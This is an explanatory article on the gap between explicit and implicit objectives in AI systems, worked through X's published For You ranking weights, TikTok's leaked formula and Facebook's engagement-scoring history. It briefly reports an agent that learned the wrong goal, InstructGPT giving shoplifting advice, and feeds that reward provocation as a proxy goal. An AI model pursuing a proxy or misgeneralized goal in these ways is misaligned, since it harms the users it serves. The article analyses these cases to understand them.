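# Explicit and implicit objectives in deployed AI systems, and how engagement goals hide in recommender feeds

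## What explicit and implicit objectives are

An AI system's explicit objective is what its developers encode for it to pursue, such as a scoring formula, a reward, or a training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). An implicit objective is an aim that describes the system's behaviour well but that no part of the design states. Often the explicit objective already describes the behaviour well. For example, a chess program that picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning plays as if it is trying to win. With other systems, an observer who saw only the behaviour would infer a different goal from the one in the code. Many people suspect this of social media feeds. Companies present these feeds as a way to show people what interests them, but the feeds often seem to fill up with provocative posts.

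Recommender feeds select and order items, such as posts or videos, for each user. X (formerly Twitter) is the only major social network that has opened parts of its ranking code (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026), so its For You feed is a good place to see the difference between explicit and implicit objectives.

X says on its help page that the For You feed draws on the accounts users follow and "topics you're interested in", and that its recommendations make it easier to find content that is "relevant, credible, and safe". The code ranks posts by a score. In the version X released in January 2026, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each action on a list, and the score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, according to documentation hosted on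 Mintlify. X released much more of the code in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that works through that release, counts about sixty separate predictions, none of them for relevance.

A third view comes from recordings of what the feed showed. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 values from a standard scale, including humility and hedonism. They then compared each person's For You feed with their Following feed, which holds only posts from accounts the person chose. Posts that clashed with a user's stated values were more likely to be boosted into For You than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Stanford HAI paid for part of the research. The researchers collected the feeds in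 September and October 2024, so they observed an older version of the system than the one whose code is now public.

The score has no term for "clashes with this person's values". If the feed reliably promotes such posts anyway, promoting them may be an implicit objective. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) makes the more general point that engagement signals drive these rankings, rather than any explicit value system, but the resulting feeds are still not neutral between values and may favour individualistic ones.

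### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

The terms "explicit" and "implicit" separate what is in the code from how the system behaves, but they leave out what the designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, uses a fuller division that goes back to Ortega and Maini (2018). The ideal objective is the good behaviour the designers have in mind. The design objective is what they actually use to build the system, and is the same as the explicit objective. The revealed objective is whatever best describes what the system then does. Where it differs from the design objective, it is an implicit objective.

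A system can therefore fail because the objective its designers specified doesn't match what they wanted, or because its behaviour doesn't match that objective. The two failures need different fixes.

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) call the gap between what designers want and what they specify "misspecification". They describe it with an old phrase from the study of organisations, "rewarding A, while hoping for B". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give a classroom example. A teacher who wants pupils to learn the material gives credit for right answers in the homework, and a pupil copies the answers from a classmate. The pupil has done exactly what the teacher specified. Offering more credit for right answers will not help, because the teacher is already getting them, so the teacher has to reward something else.

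An AI system can learn the wrong objective even when its reward is correctly specified. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a second bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It received its own past rewards as an input, so in principle it had the information to notice that following was now losing reward. The agent had learned to follow its partner because, in every situation it met in training, doing so matched visiting the spheres in the correct order.

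Here the fix is to change the training situations. In a simpler game from the same paper, agents collected apples, dodged monsters and picked up shields against them. All the agents had the same reward, but their training episodes differed in length. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer games they kept collecting shields after the monsters were dead. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had also experienced the game without monsters, and they switched to collecting apples once the monsters were gone.

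The behaviour alone may not show which gap caused it. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which still gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. Perhaps the training included so few harmful questions that "give an informative answer" fitted the ratings as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had also told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred the shoplifting advice. In that case, the fault was in the ratings themselves. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with one another on such questions, and Shah and colleagues don't decide between these explanations.

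The problem with the For You feed seems to be mostly a gap between what the company wants and the objective it built into the system. An angry reply still counts as a reply, so if the model correctly predicts that a post will draw one, and the post rises as a result, the system has carried out its explicit objective without error. However, a help page is evidence of what a company wants, not proof. A company that sells advertising may want engagement for its own sake. In that case, the system's objective matches what the company wants, and the mismatch is between what the company wants and what it tells its users.

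Shah and colleagues caution that a system has no single revealed objective, because what its behaviour reveals depends on its surroundings. "Maximise engagement" and "promote what provokes people" can describe the same feed equally well as long as provocation draws engagement. Among users who never replied in anger, the two would describe different behaviour. It is hard to say how reliably anyone can choose between them from the outside.

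### Engagement as a proxy

Engagement is the record of what users do with the items they see, such as their likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. Designers build it into the system's objective because a computer can count it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a designer can describe quite precisely which squares of an image test contain a traffic light, but that the intention behind many other tasks is hard to express in precise mathematical language. Finding items that are worth a person's time is surely one of those tasks. Ziv Epstein, first author on the X study, likewise says that platforms use engagement to assess interest because it is easy to measure.

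A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody wants. A document can move from a goal to its proxy within a few lines. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* starts with the goal of showing people content they enjoy and find interesting. It then describes models that predict what people will find "most relevant and valuable", and later refers to content "you're most likely to engage with". Each description sounds like a restatement of the one before, but only engagement is something a server can log.

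Using a proxy is reasonable. People do like and share things that interest them, and a recommender that ignored this would have little evidence of their interests. The problem arises when the system optimises for the proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

One reason is selection. Suppose that a reader replies to some posts because they interest her and to others because they annoy her, and write a post's score as

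S = V + A,

where V is the interest and A the annoyance. Suppose also that V and A vary independently, along the same bell curve. Then a post whose score stands 4 points above the average is, on average, only 2 points above it in interest. Annoyance supplies the other 2. For a post near the middle of the range the discrepancy is small, and the score is a fair guide. A feed, however, does not serve posts from the middle. By the count in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's system gathers a few thousand candidates for one request and shows 35. The harder the selection, the further up the scale the surviving posts lie, and the more annoyance comes along with the interest. If annoyance varies more widely than interest does, its share of the surplus is larger than half.

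The other reason is that people adapt to the measure, as the pupil with the copied homework did. Writers who learn that replies raise a post's rank will write posts to attract replies. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code as of December 2026, Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply, and that X says predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards its rank. Mick could not confirm that the rule is in effect because one switch is missing from the public code. Still, X would have little need for such a label if people replied only to posts that interested them.

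### Stated and revealed preferences

Defenders of engagement have a serious argument, which is that actions are better evidence than words. Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what their behaviour is taken to show they want. On this view a woman who tells a survey that she wants sober news, and who then spends her evening in quarrels, wanted the quarrels. (A revealed preference belongs to the user. A revealed objective belongs to the system.)

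The argument that engagement shows what people want is weaker when the same people say that what they were shown left them worse off. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) treat clicks, shares and likes as revealed preferences and compare Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement-based ranking showed users more emotionally charged posts that attacked the opposing political group, and users said those posts made them feel worse.

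The kind of behaviour measured also matters. In the X study, the clash with users' values showed up in replies, as Epstein told 404 Media in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), and replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions. Stanford HAI summarised the finding more broadly, saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. A like and a furious reply are both choices, but reading both as requests for more of the same requires an extra assumption. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, thinks platforms make the mistake of reading them that way.

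Some preferences cannot show up in engagement. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to put together news feeds for invented users. Participants clearly distinguished the posts that tend to attract engagement from the posts that an ideal feed would put first. They also considered the diversity and balance of perspectives across the whole feed, and traded off values such as trustworthiness and relevance. Someone who wants a balanced feed has no way to express that through engagement, because a click applies only to a single post.

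What people say they want may also be a poor guide, because survey answers may describe the person someone would like to be. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that users might still prefer divisive or hostile content after reflection, so they tested a ranking by stated preferences instead of assuming it would help. Designers who reject engagement as the objective still have to decide what the ideal objective is, and people's behaviour and stated preferences are not the only candidates. Kenton and colleagues summarise a list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel that also includes instructions, the preferences people would have if they were well informed, their well-being, and the values of society at large.

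### Three senses of "hidden"

People who say that a feed has a hidden goal can mean quite different things.

Calling an objective implicit may mean that it is written in the code but users are not told about it. This was roughly the position at X until August 2026. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, complained that the January code release was a "redacted" version that made real auditing impossible, Engadget reported. The August release included the parameters that weigh the different signals, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X still withholds the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, on the ground that publishing them would help spammers. Anyone who can read a code repository can now find the engagement goal. The feed's help page lists popularity among the signals but does not mention a score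 built from predicted actions. X's public page *For You Home Timeline Recommendations* names likes, reposts and replies, and gives the purpose as "a positive experience".

Or they may mean that the goal is written down but has a consequence that nobody foresaw. Any engineer at X could have read the line that rewards predicted replies, but the code doesn't show what people reply to, which determined the posts that line would raise to the top. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in a post quoted by 404 Media that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response. X then gave predicted replies much more weight when the post comes from a friend, and Bier said that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If Bier's own figure is right, it suggests that the provocation came from the reply term and not from a separate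 source in the system. Leaving such a consequence in place is a decision once the company knows about it. Bier said that X was aware of the effect by the time of the change, but he did not say whether anyone had expected it when X first set the weights.

In the remaining sense, the goal is written nowhere and comes from training or selection. DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent learned to follow its partner, although its reward code contained no such goal. Something similar could in principle happen to a feed. If a company tests many versions and keeps whichever holds users longest, the surviving versions may share a tendency that no engineer wrote or chose. A recommender that learns over long periods might also learn to steer its users towards tastes that are easier to serve. There is much less evidence that deployed feeds do this than there is about scoring formulas.

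The word "hidden" does not by itself imply deliberate concealment. A company may keep a formula secret on purpose, but it may also be unaware of a side effect or tendency of its system.

Saying that a feed has an objective does not imply that it has intentions either. Shah and colleagues call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view that behaviour as performing the task well. Their definition does not require the system to represent the goal internally or want to reach it. In one of their examples, they gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked sums, each with exactly two unknown letters whose values the model had to request from the user. When then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded with "What's 6?" This behaviour is consistent with a goal of asking at least one question before answering, even if Gopher had no desire to ask. Kenton and colleagues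 connect this usage to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one treats a system as an agent with an objective because doing so predicts its behaviour well, whether or not the objective matches any identifiable part of the machinery. On this reading, someone who says that a feed has the goal of provoking people is predicting which posts will rise, and that prediction can be wrong.

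## How a feed turns predicted actions into a ranking

X's For You feed scores posts by predicted actions, a method called engagement-based ranking. Each prediction is for one user and one post, and a weight sets how much it counts. Twitter published code and weights for an earlier version of this system in 2023. X has since replaced it with one built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, and published the new code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). That release included the formula but not the weights. Elon Musk, who controls X, promised an update every four weeks, but the next one in X's documentation came on 15 May, still without the weights. X added them in a much larger release on 13 August.

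### Gathering candidates

X has too many posts for a large model to score every one for every user, so the system first gathers candidates. One component, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, looks for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It narrows millions of possible posts to a small selection, according to Antipov's (2026) report on the August code, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

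Phoenix searches for strangers' posts with two neural networks. One turns the user's features and engagement history into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. Phoenix multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. Past engagement therefore shapes the feed before any post is scored, and a stranger's post that this search misses is left out however well it would have scored.

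The system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, the user's own posts, and posts that come from accounts or contain words the user has blocked or muted. These filters are written rules, so a person can read them and predict what they will do.

Another set of filters runs after the ranking and removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that X skips when the user follows a post's author. X can therefore hide a post from people who don't follow its author and still show it to those who do.

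### Predicting what the user will do

The posts that pass filtering go to a second part of Phoenix, which predicts what the user will do with each one. It bases these predictions mainly on the user's recent behaviour, which covers the last 128 posts the user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. For each post, it produces a list of probabilities for actions such as replying. A reply probability of 0.02 is a prediction of about two replies for every hundred times the feed shows a post like this to a user like this.

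The May documentation lists fifteen predicted actions. X treats eleven of them as welcome: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, sharing, clicking on the post, visiting the author's profile, following the author, watching a video, enlarging a photo, and dwelling on the post. The other four are marking the post "not interested", blocking, muting, and reporting. The scoring code from early 2026 had eighteen terms, and the August code has about sixty.

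X built the model so that a post gets the same predicted probabilities whichever posts it is competing with. This lets the system store the scores and reuse them if the user refreshes within three minutes. But the model cannot take account of the feed as a whole. If a user is already about to see nine posts about the same quarrel, the predicted probabilities for a tenth do not fall. A later step has to add any variety or balance.

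### Adding up the predictions

The system combines the predictions into a single number:

score = Σ weight × P(action).

The Σ means the system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results. The negative weights lower a post's score if the model predicts that the user will object to it.

The code X published at the start of 2026 referred to the weights by names such as FAVORITE_WEIGHT, as skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* shows, but it omitted their values. Without those values, the formula does not determine which of two posts ranks higher. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, but a 2% chance of liking post B and the same chance of replying to it. If likes and replies count equally, A scores much higher.

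Twitter published its ranking weights in 2023, and Social Media Today listed them as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Under those weights, post A scores 0.05 for likes and 0.027 for replies, or 0.077 in total. Post B scores 0.01 and 0.27, or 0.28 in total, so it ranks higher even though its predicted chance of a like is a fifth of A's. The August 2026 code keeps the like weight at 0.5 but lowers the reply weight to 5, so B still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin.

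| Weights | Score of post A | Score of post B |
|---|---|---|
| Like 0.5, reply 0.5 (invented) | 0.051 | 0.020 |
| Like 0.5, reply 13.5 (Twitter, 2023) | 0.077 | 0.280 |
| Like 0.5, reply 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.060 | 0.110 |

If a like has a weight of 0.5, the two posts tie when a reply has a weight of about 2.2. The January code showed that the system rewarded both actions, but not whether X set the reply weight above or below that value.

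In the 2023 weights, a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted for 75, as much as 150 likes. These numbers came from a documentation file rather than the ranking code, which lacked key parameters, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an analysis by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Published weights may also be out of date, since the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a guide to the 2023 code, says Twitter could change them without deploying new software.

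### Why the penalties look so large

Twitter's 2023 weight for a report was −369, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Under the 2023 weights, post B would fall below post A if the user had more than about a one in 1,800 chance of reporting B and no chance of reporting A. In August 2026 the weight for a report was −234. Readers divided 234 by 0.5, the weight for a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

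That reading is wrong because the formula uses the predicted chance that this particular user will like or report a post, not the number of people who already have. Antipov reports that X added a comment to the code on 14 August explaining this and noting that the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. The penalty for a report is large because it is multiplied by this tiny probability. If a report were exactly a thousand times less likely than a like, an average post would lose 0.234 points to the report term for every 0.5 points it gained from likes.

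Under the August weights, the report penalty moves B below A once B's chance of a report passes about 0.021%. At the average ratio of reports to likes, a post with B's 2% chance of a like would have a report chance below 0.002%, so B would need about ten times the usual number of reports for its likes before the penalty changed the order. Milder complaints could also change it. The weight for "not interested" is −43.2, so a 0.12% chance of that response would be enough. Whether the penalties restrain irritating posts depends on how often irritated people use these buttons and how often they just reply.

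The weights are also a poor guide to what X values. X sets them partly to make up for how rare an action is, so a high weight can mean that X values the action highly, that few people do it, or both. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, the highest of any ordinary positive action and forty times that of a like. But copied links add more to a post's score than likes do only if the user is more than one-fortieth as likely to copy the link as to like the post. Social Media Today, drawing on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, described the algorithm as primarily focused on driving shares, which may be right, but the weight isn't enough to show it.

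Some predictions currently have no effect on the score. The August code predicts whether a user will dwell on a post but gives that prediction a weight of zero. It separately predicts how many seconds the user will spend on the post and gives each second a weight of 0.004, the smallest weight in use. Reading time can still matter a good deal, because on the raw numbers ten expected seconds add 0.04 to the score, nearly as much as a 10% chance of a like.

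### Adjusting the scores

X's August code changes the weighted sum in several ways to produce the final score, all using rules that engineers wrote by hand.

The feed multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from an account the user does follow. If post B comes from an unfollowed account, its score falls from 0.11 to 0.0825, which is still higher than the 0.06 of post A, an original post from a followed account.

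That result can reverse when the user and post A's author follow each other, because an original post can then earn a bonus of 15 on top of the usual reply weight of 5. With replies worth 20, post A scores 0.09 and ranks above the stranger's post B. This appears to be the change that Bier credited with reducing ragebait. 404 Media reported that Bier called it a "15x boost", but the August code adds the bonus to the usual weight, so the reply term for a friend's post becomes four times as large, not fifteen. The bonus is also multiplied by the predicted chance of a reply, so a friend's post that the user would enjoy without replying gains almost nothing.

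Another rule stops one author from filling the feed. The first post by an author keeps its full score, and each later one gets a smaller share:

share = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ,

where k is the number of that author's posts already ranked above it. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and no post keeps less than a quarter. X also lifts an occasional post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place, so that the system can learn how people respond to it.

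Finally, the system picks a set from roughly the top 150 posts that balances high scores with variety. The balance is set to 0.65, on a scale where variety dominates at 0 and only the score matters at 1. The system sorts the chosen posts by score and keeps 50, which leaves some to spare when the visibility checks remove posts. The advertising system may still move posts so that adverts appear next to material advertisers will accept.

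These rules correct for things the weighted sum leaves out, such as repetition. The sum is still the main objective, because the rules adjust the score it produces, and that score is low for a post that nobody would like, answer or share.

### What other platforms disclose

TikTok's formula became known through a leak. In December 2021 Ben Smith of the *New York Times* described an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", which gave this simplified version:

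score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play).

P is again a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is a value that works like one of X's weights. According to the document, the real equation was much more complicated but followed the same logic.

TikTok's formula closely resembles X's, and the differences come from what people do on each service. TikTok shows one video at a time, so how long someone watches is informative even if they never press a button. The simplified formula has no penalty for unwelcome videos, although the full one may have one. The simplified version also gives no numbers for the V terms, which raises the same problem as X's January code. An outsider can see that TikTok rewards both comments and viewing time, but not how many seconds of viewing a comment is worth.

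Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes Facebook's goal as showing posts from the people, interests and ideas that users "find valuable". Elsewhere, Meta lists many of the signals and predictions its systems use. Readers can learn from these documents which kinds of behaviour Meta measures, but they cannot calculate which of two posts its formula would rank higher, because Meta has not released its ranking code as X has. Outsiders know the weights Facebook used in 2018 only because internal documents leaked.

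### What engineers write and what the model learns

X's engineers choose which actions the model predicts, how much each one counts, and how to adjust the result. These choices are part of the explicit objective. The engineers do not choose which posts get which actions, and the formula has no term for politics or anger. If the model predicts that an insult is likely to get a reply, it does so because similar users replied to similar posts in its training data.

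The same weights can therefore produce very different feeds. Imagine two services that both count a reply as ten likes, but people mostly reply to gardening questions on one and to insults on the other. Trained on those replies, the first service's model will rank questions higher and the second's will rank insults higher, though the scoring code is identical. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that two models with different algorithms but the same data will usually behave more alike than two with the same algorithm but different data.

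X has deliberately enlarged the learned part of its ranking system. In its documentation, the company says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that someone chooses to compute and give the model, such as how often a user has replied to a particular author. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as a fixed bonus for posts with pictures. The 2023 system had many of both, spread across many components. In the new system, the transformer receives the user's history more or less directly and learns which patterns matter.

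Replacing hand-written rules with a transformer gives engineers less code to maintain, and the model can find patterns that nobody thought to describe. But its tendencies are harder to locate. If a written rule that gives pictures a bonus turns out to favour misleading pictures, an engineer can find the line and delete it, whereas a transformer that has learned the same tendency stores it across a great many unlabelled numerical parameters. Gregor Wiedemann, one of the experts whose views appear in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considered the transformer version less transparent than the old code for this reason.

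The current system differs from the 2023 one in degree. The older ranker was also a trained model, and Twitter withheld its parameters and data too. X still uses some handwritten rules, such as the discount for strangers and the bonus for friends. It has mainly removed the handwritten description of posts and users that the old model took as input. That description never fully explained the model's predictions, but readers could learn from it what information the model used.

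X has published more of its code, but the code does not show what the live model has learned. In May X released a miniature Phoenix model that anyone can run, and in August it added the code for training the full one, with synthetic data to try it on. Outside researchers with early access managed to train and run the scoring system, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This is good evidence that the code works, but synthetic data cannot show what X's users actually reply to. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, notes that X has not released the live model's trained parameters. X has also not released the code that assembles each user's history.

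It is also unclear whether X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the public version, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check could settle whether the live system uses the published weights. To learn which posts the weights raise in the ranking, reviewers would also need to run the live model on real posts or record what it puts in people's feeds.

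In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said it wanted the August release to let people find out for themselves "why they see particular content". An engineer inside X can now explain the ranking of a single post in terms outsiders can follow, by saying that the model put the chance of a reply at 2% and the code gives a reply a weight of 5. It is harder to explain why the model gave that reply a 2% chance for that person and that post, and the published code does not contain the answer.

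## Why weighting engagement can favour provocation

A model that predicts replies learns from the posts people have replied to before. Suppose a woman on X likes thirty posts about birds in one week and replies to two posts she found insulting. Her record contains the replies but not her reasons for them. From many records like hers, the model learns to predict, accurately, that such users seldom reply to posts about birds and quite often reply to insulting ones.

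Because the ranking gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, a post can rise in a user's feed if it becomes slightly more likely to provoke her into replying, even if she becomes much less likely to like it.

Each insult a user sees gives her another chance to reply, and the model uses her new replies in its next predictions. If she objects only by arguing, the system counts her objections in favour of similar posts.

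The result isn't obviously bad for her, since she chose to reply and may benefit from the arguments.

### How more engagement can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of a person who keeps choosing something that leaves her worse off. They compare her to a party guest who may finish a bowl of potato chips while hoping that nobody refills it. A considerate host who judges by the empty bowl will refill it. Like the host, the platform in the model wants its users to be as well off as possible, but it can see only how long they stay.

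The user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and she reads items one at a time. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side while that side still wants more. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. Otherwise it is done and gains nothing from further items. Every item also takes up time that would be worth W to her if spent on something else.

The impulsive side reacts faster. Each item appeals to it with probability p, and when one does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The reflective side can end the session only after an item that does not appeal to the impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

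On average the reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive side then keeps her for another p/(1 − p). This gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The last term is the time she loses after she has had enough. Her reflective side also decides whether to open the app at all, and she stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

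Suppose an item is worth 3 and costs 1, and q is 0.8, so the reflective side wants five items on average. The table shows what happens as the platform picks increasingly moreish content and nothing else about the content changes.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected items per session | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

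A platform that tracks session length records it nearly tripling, from 5 items to 14, while the user's benefit falls from 10 to 1. Engagement peaks at 15 items, when p is 10/11 and her net benefit is zero. If the content is slightly more moreish, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues see the same pattern in heavy users who suddenly announce they are deleting their accounts.

Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. If p is zero and the content holds the reflective side's interest for nine items on average, the benefit is 18. The user in the table also reads nine items when p is 0.8, but the benefit is only 6. The platform cannot tell from the average session length which kind of content it is serving. It could find out by asking people how much they had meant to read. The user in the table would say five items, and the other four would be a sign of moreishness.

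Moreish content is not always bad for the user, because people may also enjoy what grips them. Suppose that v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user's benefit grows at first, peaking at about 11.5 when p is 0.55 and she reads about six items. Her benefit then falls while engagement keeps growing, until she reads about 20 items a session and gets no benefit. A company that saw its users grow happier when it first raised engagement would be wrong to conclude that it should keep raising it.

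Kleinberg and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if the most engaging content available is worse for the user than the best content available, it is either more moreish or holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. An example of the second kind is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. They also prove that if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit.

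The model does not include anger, and it measures engagement by session length, not replies. Applying it to provocation means assuming that an angry reply is usually an impulse that the user's reflective side would not endorse. Some angry replies are surely deliberate, such as a doctor's answer to a false claim about vaccines. A defender of engagement could also fairly object that the model counts only the reflective side's benefit and so gives no value to the pleasure of a quarrel.

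Some evidence suggests that people divide in roughly this way. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. The results suggest that people are more likely to choose the first kind and enjoy it more, but feel that their time was less well spent and are less willing to pay for the service or return to it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that engagement-based ranking kept people on Twitter for longer, although they were less likely to prefer the political tweets it selected.

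### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook tried to make engagement a better proxy for its stated goal. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people", as SiliconANGLE (2018) reported. He said research had found passive viewing, especially of video, to be worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

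The change was also meant to reverse a decline in engagement, a reason the company publicised less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports, based on internal documents, that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook measured its success with a points system in which a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports similar values in the ranking formula itself, where from 2017 a reaction counted for five likes and a reply for up to 30. Facebook had told the public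 only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

Facebook gave all five reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) the same weight. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the headline on Merrill and Oremus's report for implying that the company had singled out anger. The numbers support this criticism, because across the whole site the extra weight added far more points to posts that people loved than to posts that angered them. A Facebook document from 2020 put angry reactions at 429 million a week, against 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry reactions would come to about 2 billion points and the loves to 55 billion.

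But a feed ranks individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on some of them. Nieman Lab (2021) recalled data in which the angry reaction dominated many pages, with Fox News drawing nearly twice as many as anyone else. The weight gave such posts a large boost, even though users had chosen the button to show that the posts made them angry. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged a user to press the angry button to signal dislike, although doing so would lead Facebook to show similar posts more often.

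Comments may have mattered more than emojis, because they earned more points. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were the ones going viral. One BuzzFeed list, about things that white people say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with other commenters about race. If just a tenth of those comments counted as significant, they earned 48,000 points, the same as 48,000 likes.

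In late 2017, before the change, an employee asked on an internal message board whether the weight on reactions would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones, according to a report linked by the newsletter Canal Meio. After the change, a team of data scientists wrote in a memo that it had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They blamed much of this on the heavy weight given to reshared posts, which were unusually likely to contain misinformation and violent content.

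The change also affected what people wrote. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party estimated that 80% of its posts were negative, up from half, and attributed the shift to the algorithm. Parties in Spain told the company that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. All these complaints came from people with an interest in blaming Facebook (BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018), but they fit what the company's own researchers were finding.

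Some of the intended benefits appeared. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and the decline in comments slowed. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But in repeated Facebook surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions. In 2018 it cut the weight of every reaction from five times that of a like to four. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news, and employees proposed reducing the weight of angry reactions or setting it to zero. The company dropped the plan at the last minute. An employee later wrote that the company had chosen caution because it preferred not to treat some emotions differently from others. In 2020, after research showed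 that users disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half times that of a like. That September it set the weight of angry reactions to zero and raised love and sad reactions to twice that of a like.

Penalties had not solved the problem. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, which was usually enough to push the post far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, and a few posts scored as much as a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top.

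After Facebook cut the weight of the anger reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. This is better evidence than the complaints, because Facebook changed the formula and then observed a change in the feed. But the anger weight may not explain the whole change, since Facebook adjusted other signals as part of the same effort. For example, it stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each.

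Zuckerberg was more reluctant when a fix might reduce engagement. In the spring of 2020, Facebook removed the boost that civic and health posts got if they were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and early tests suggested that this reduced false content. A team then proposed doing the same for other subjects. According to the team leader's notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, as measured by the points.

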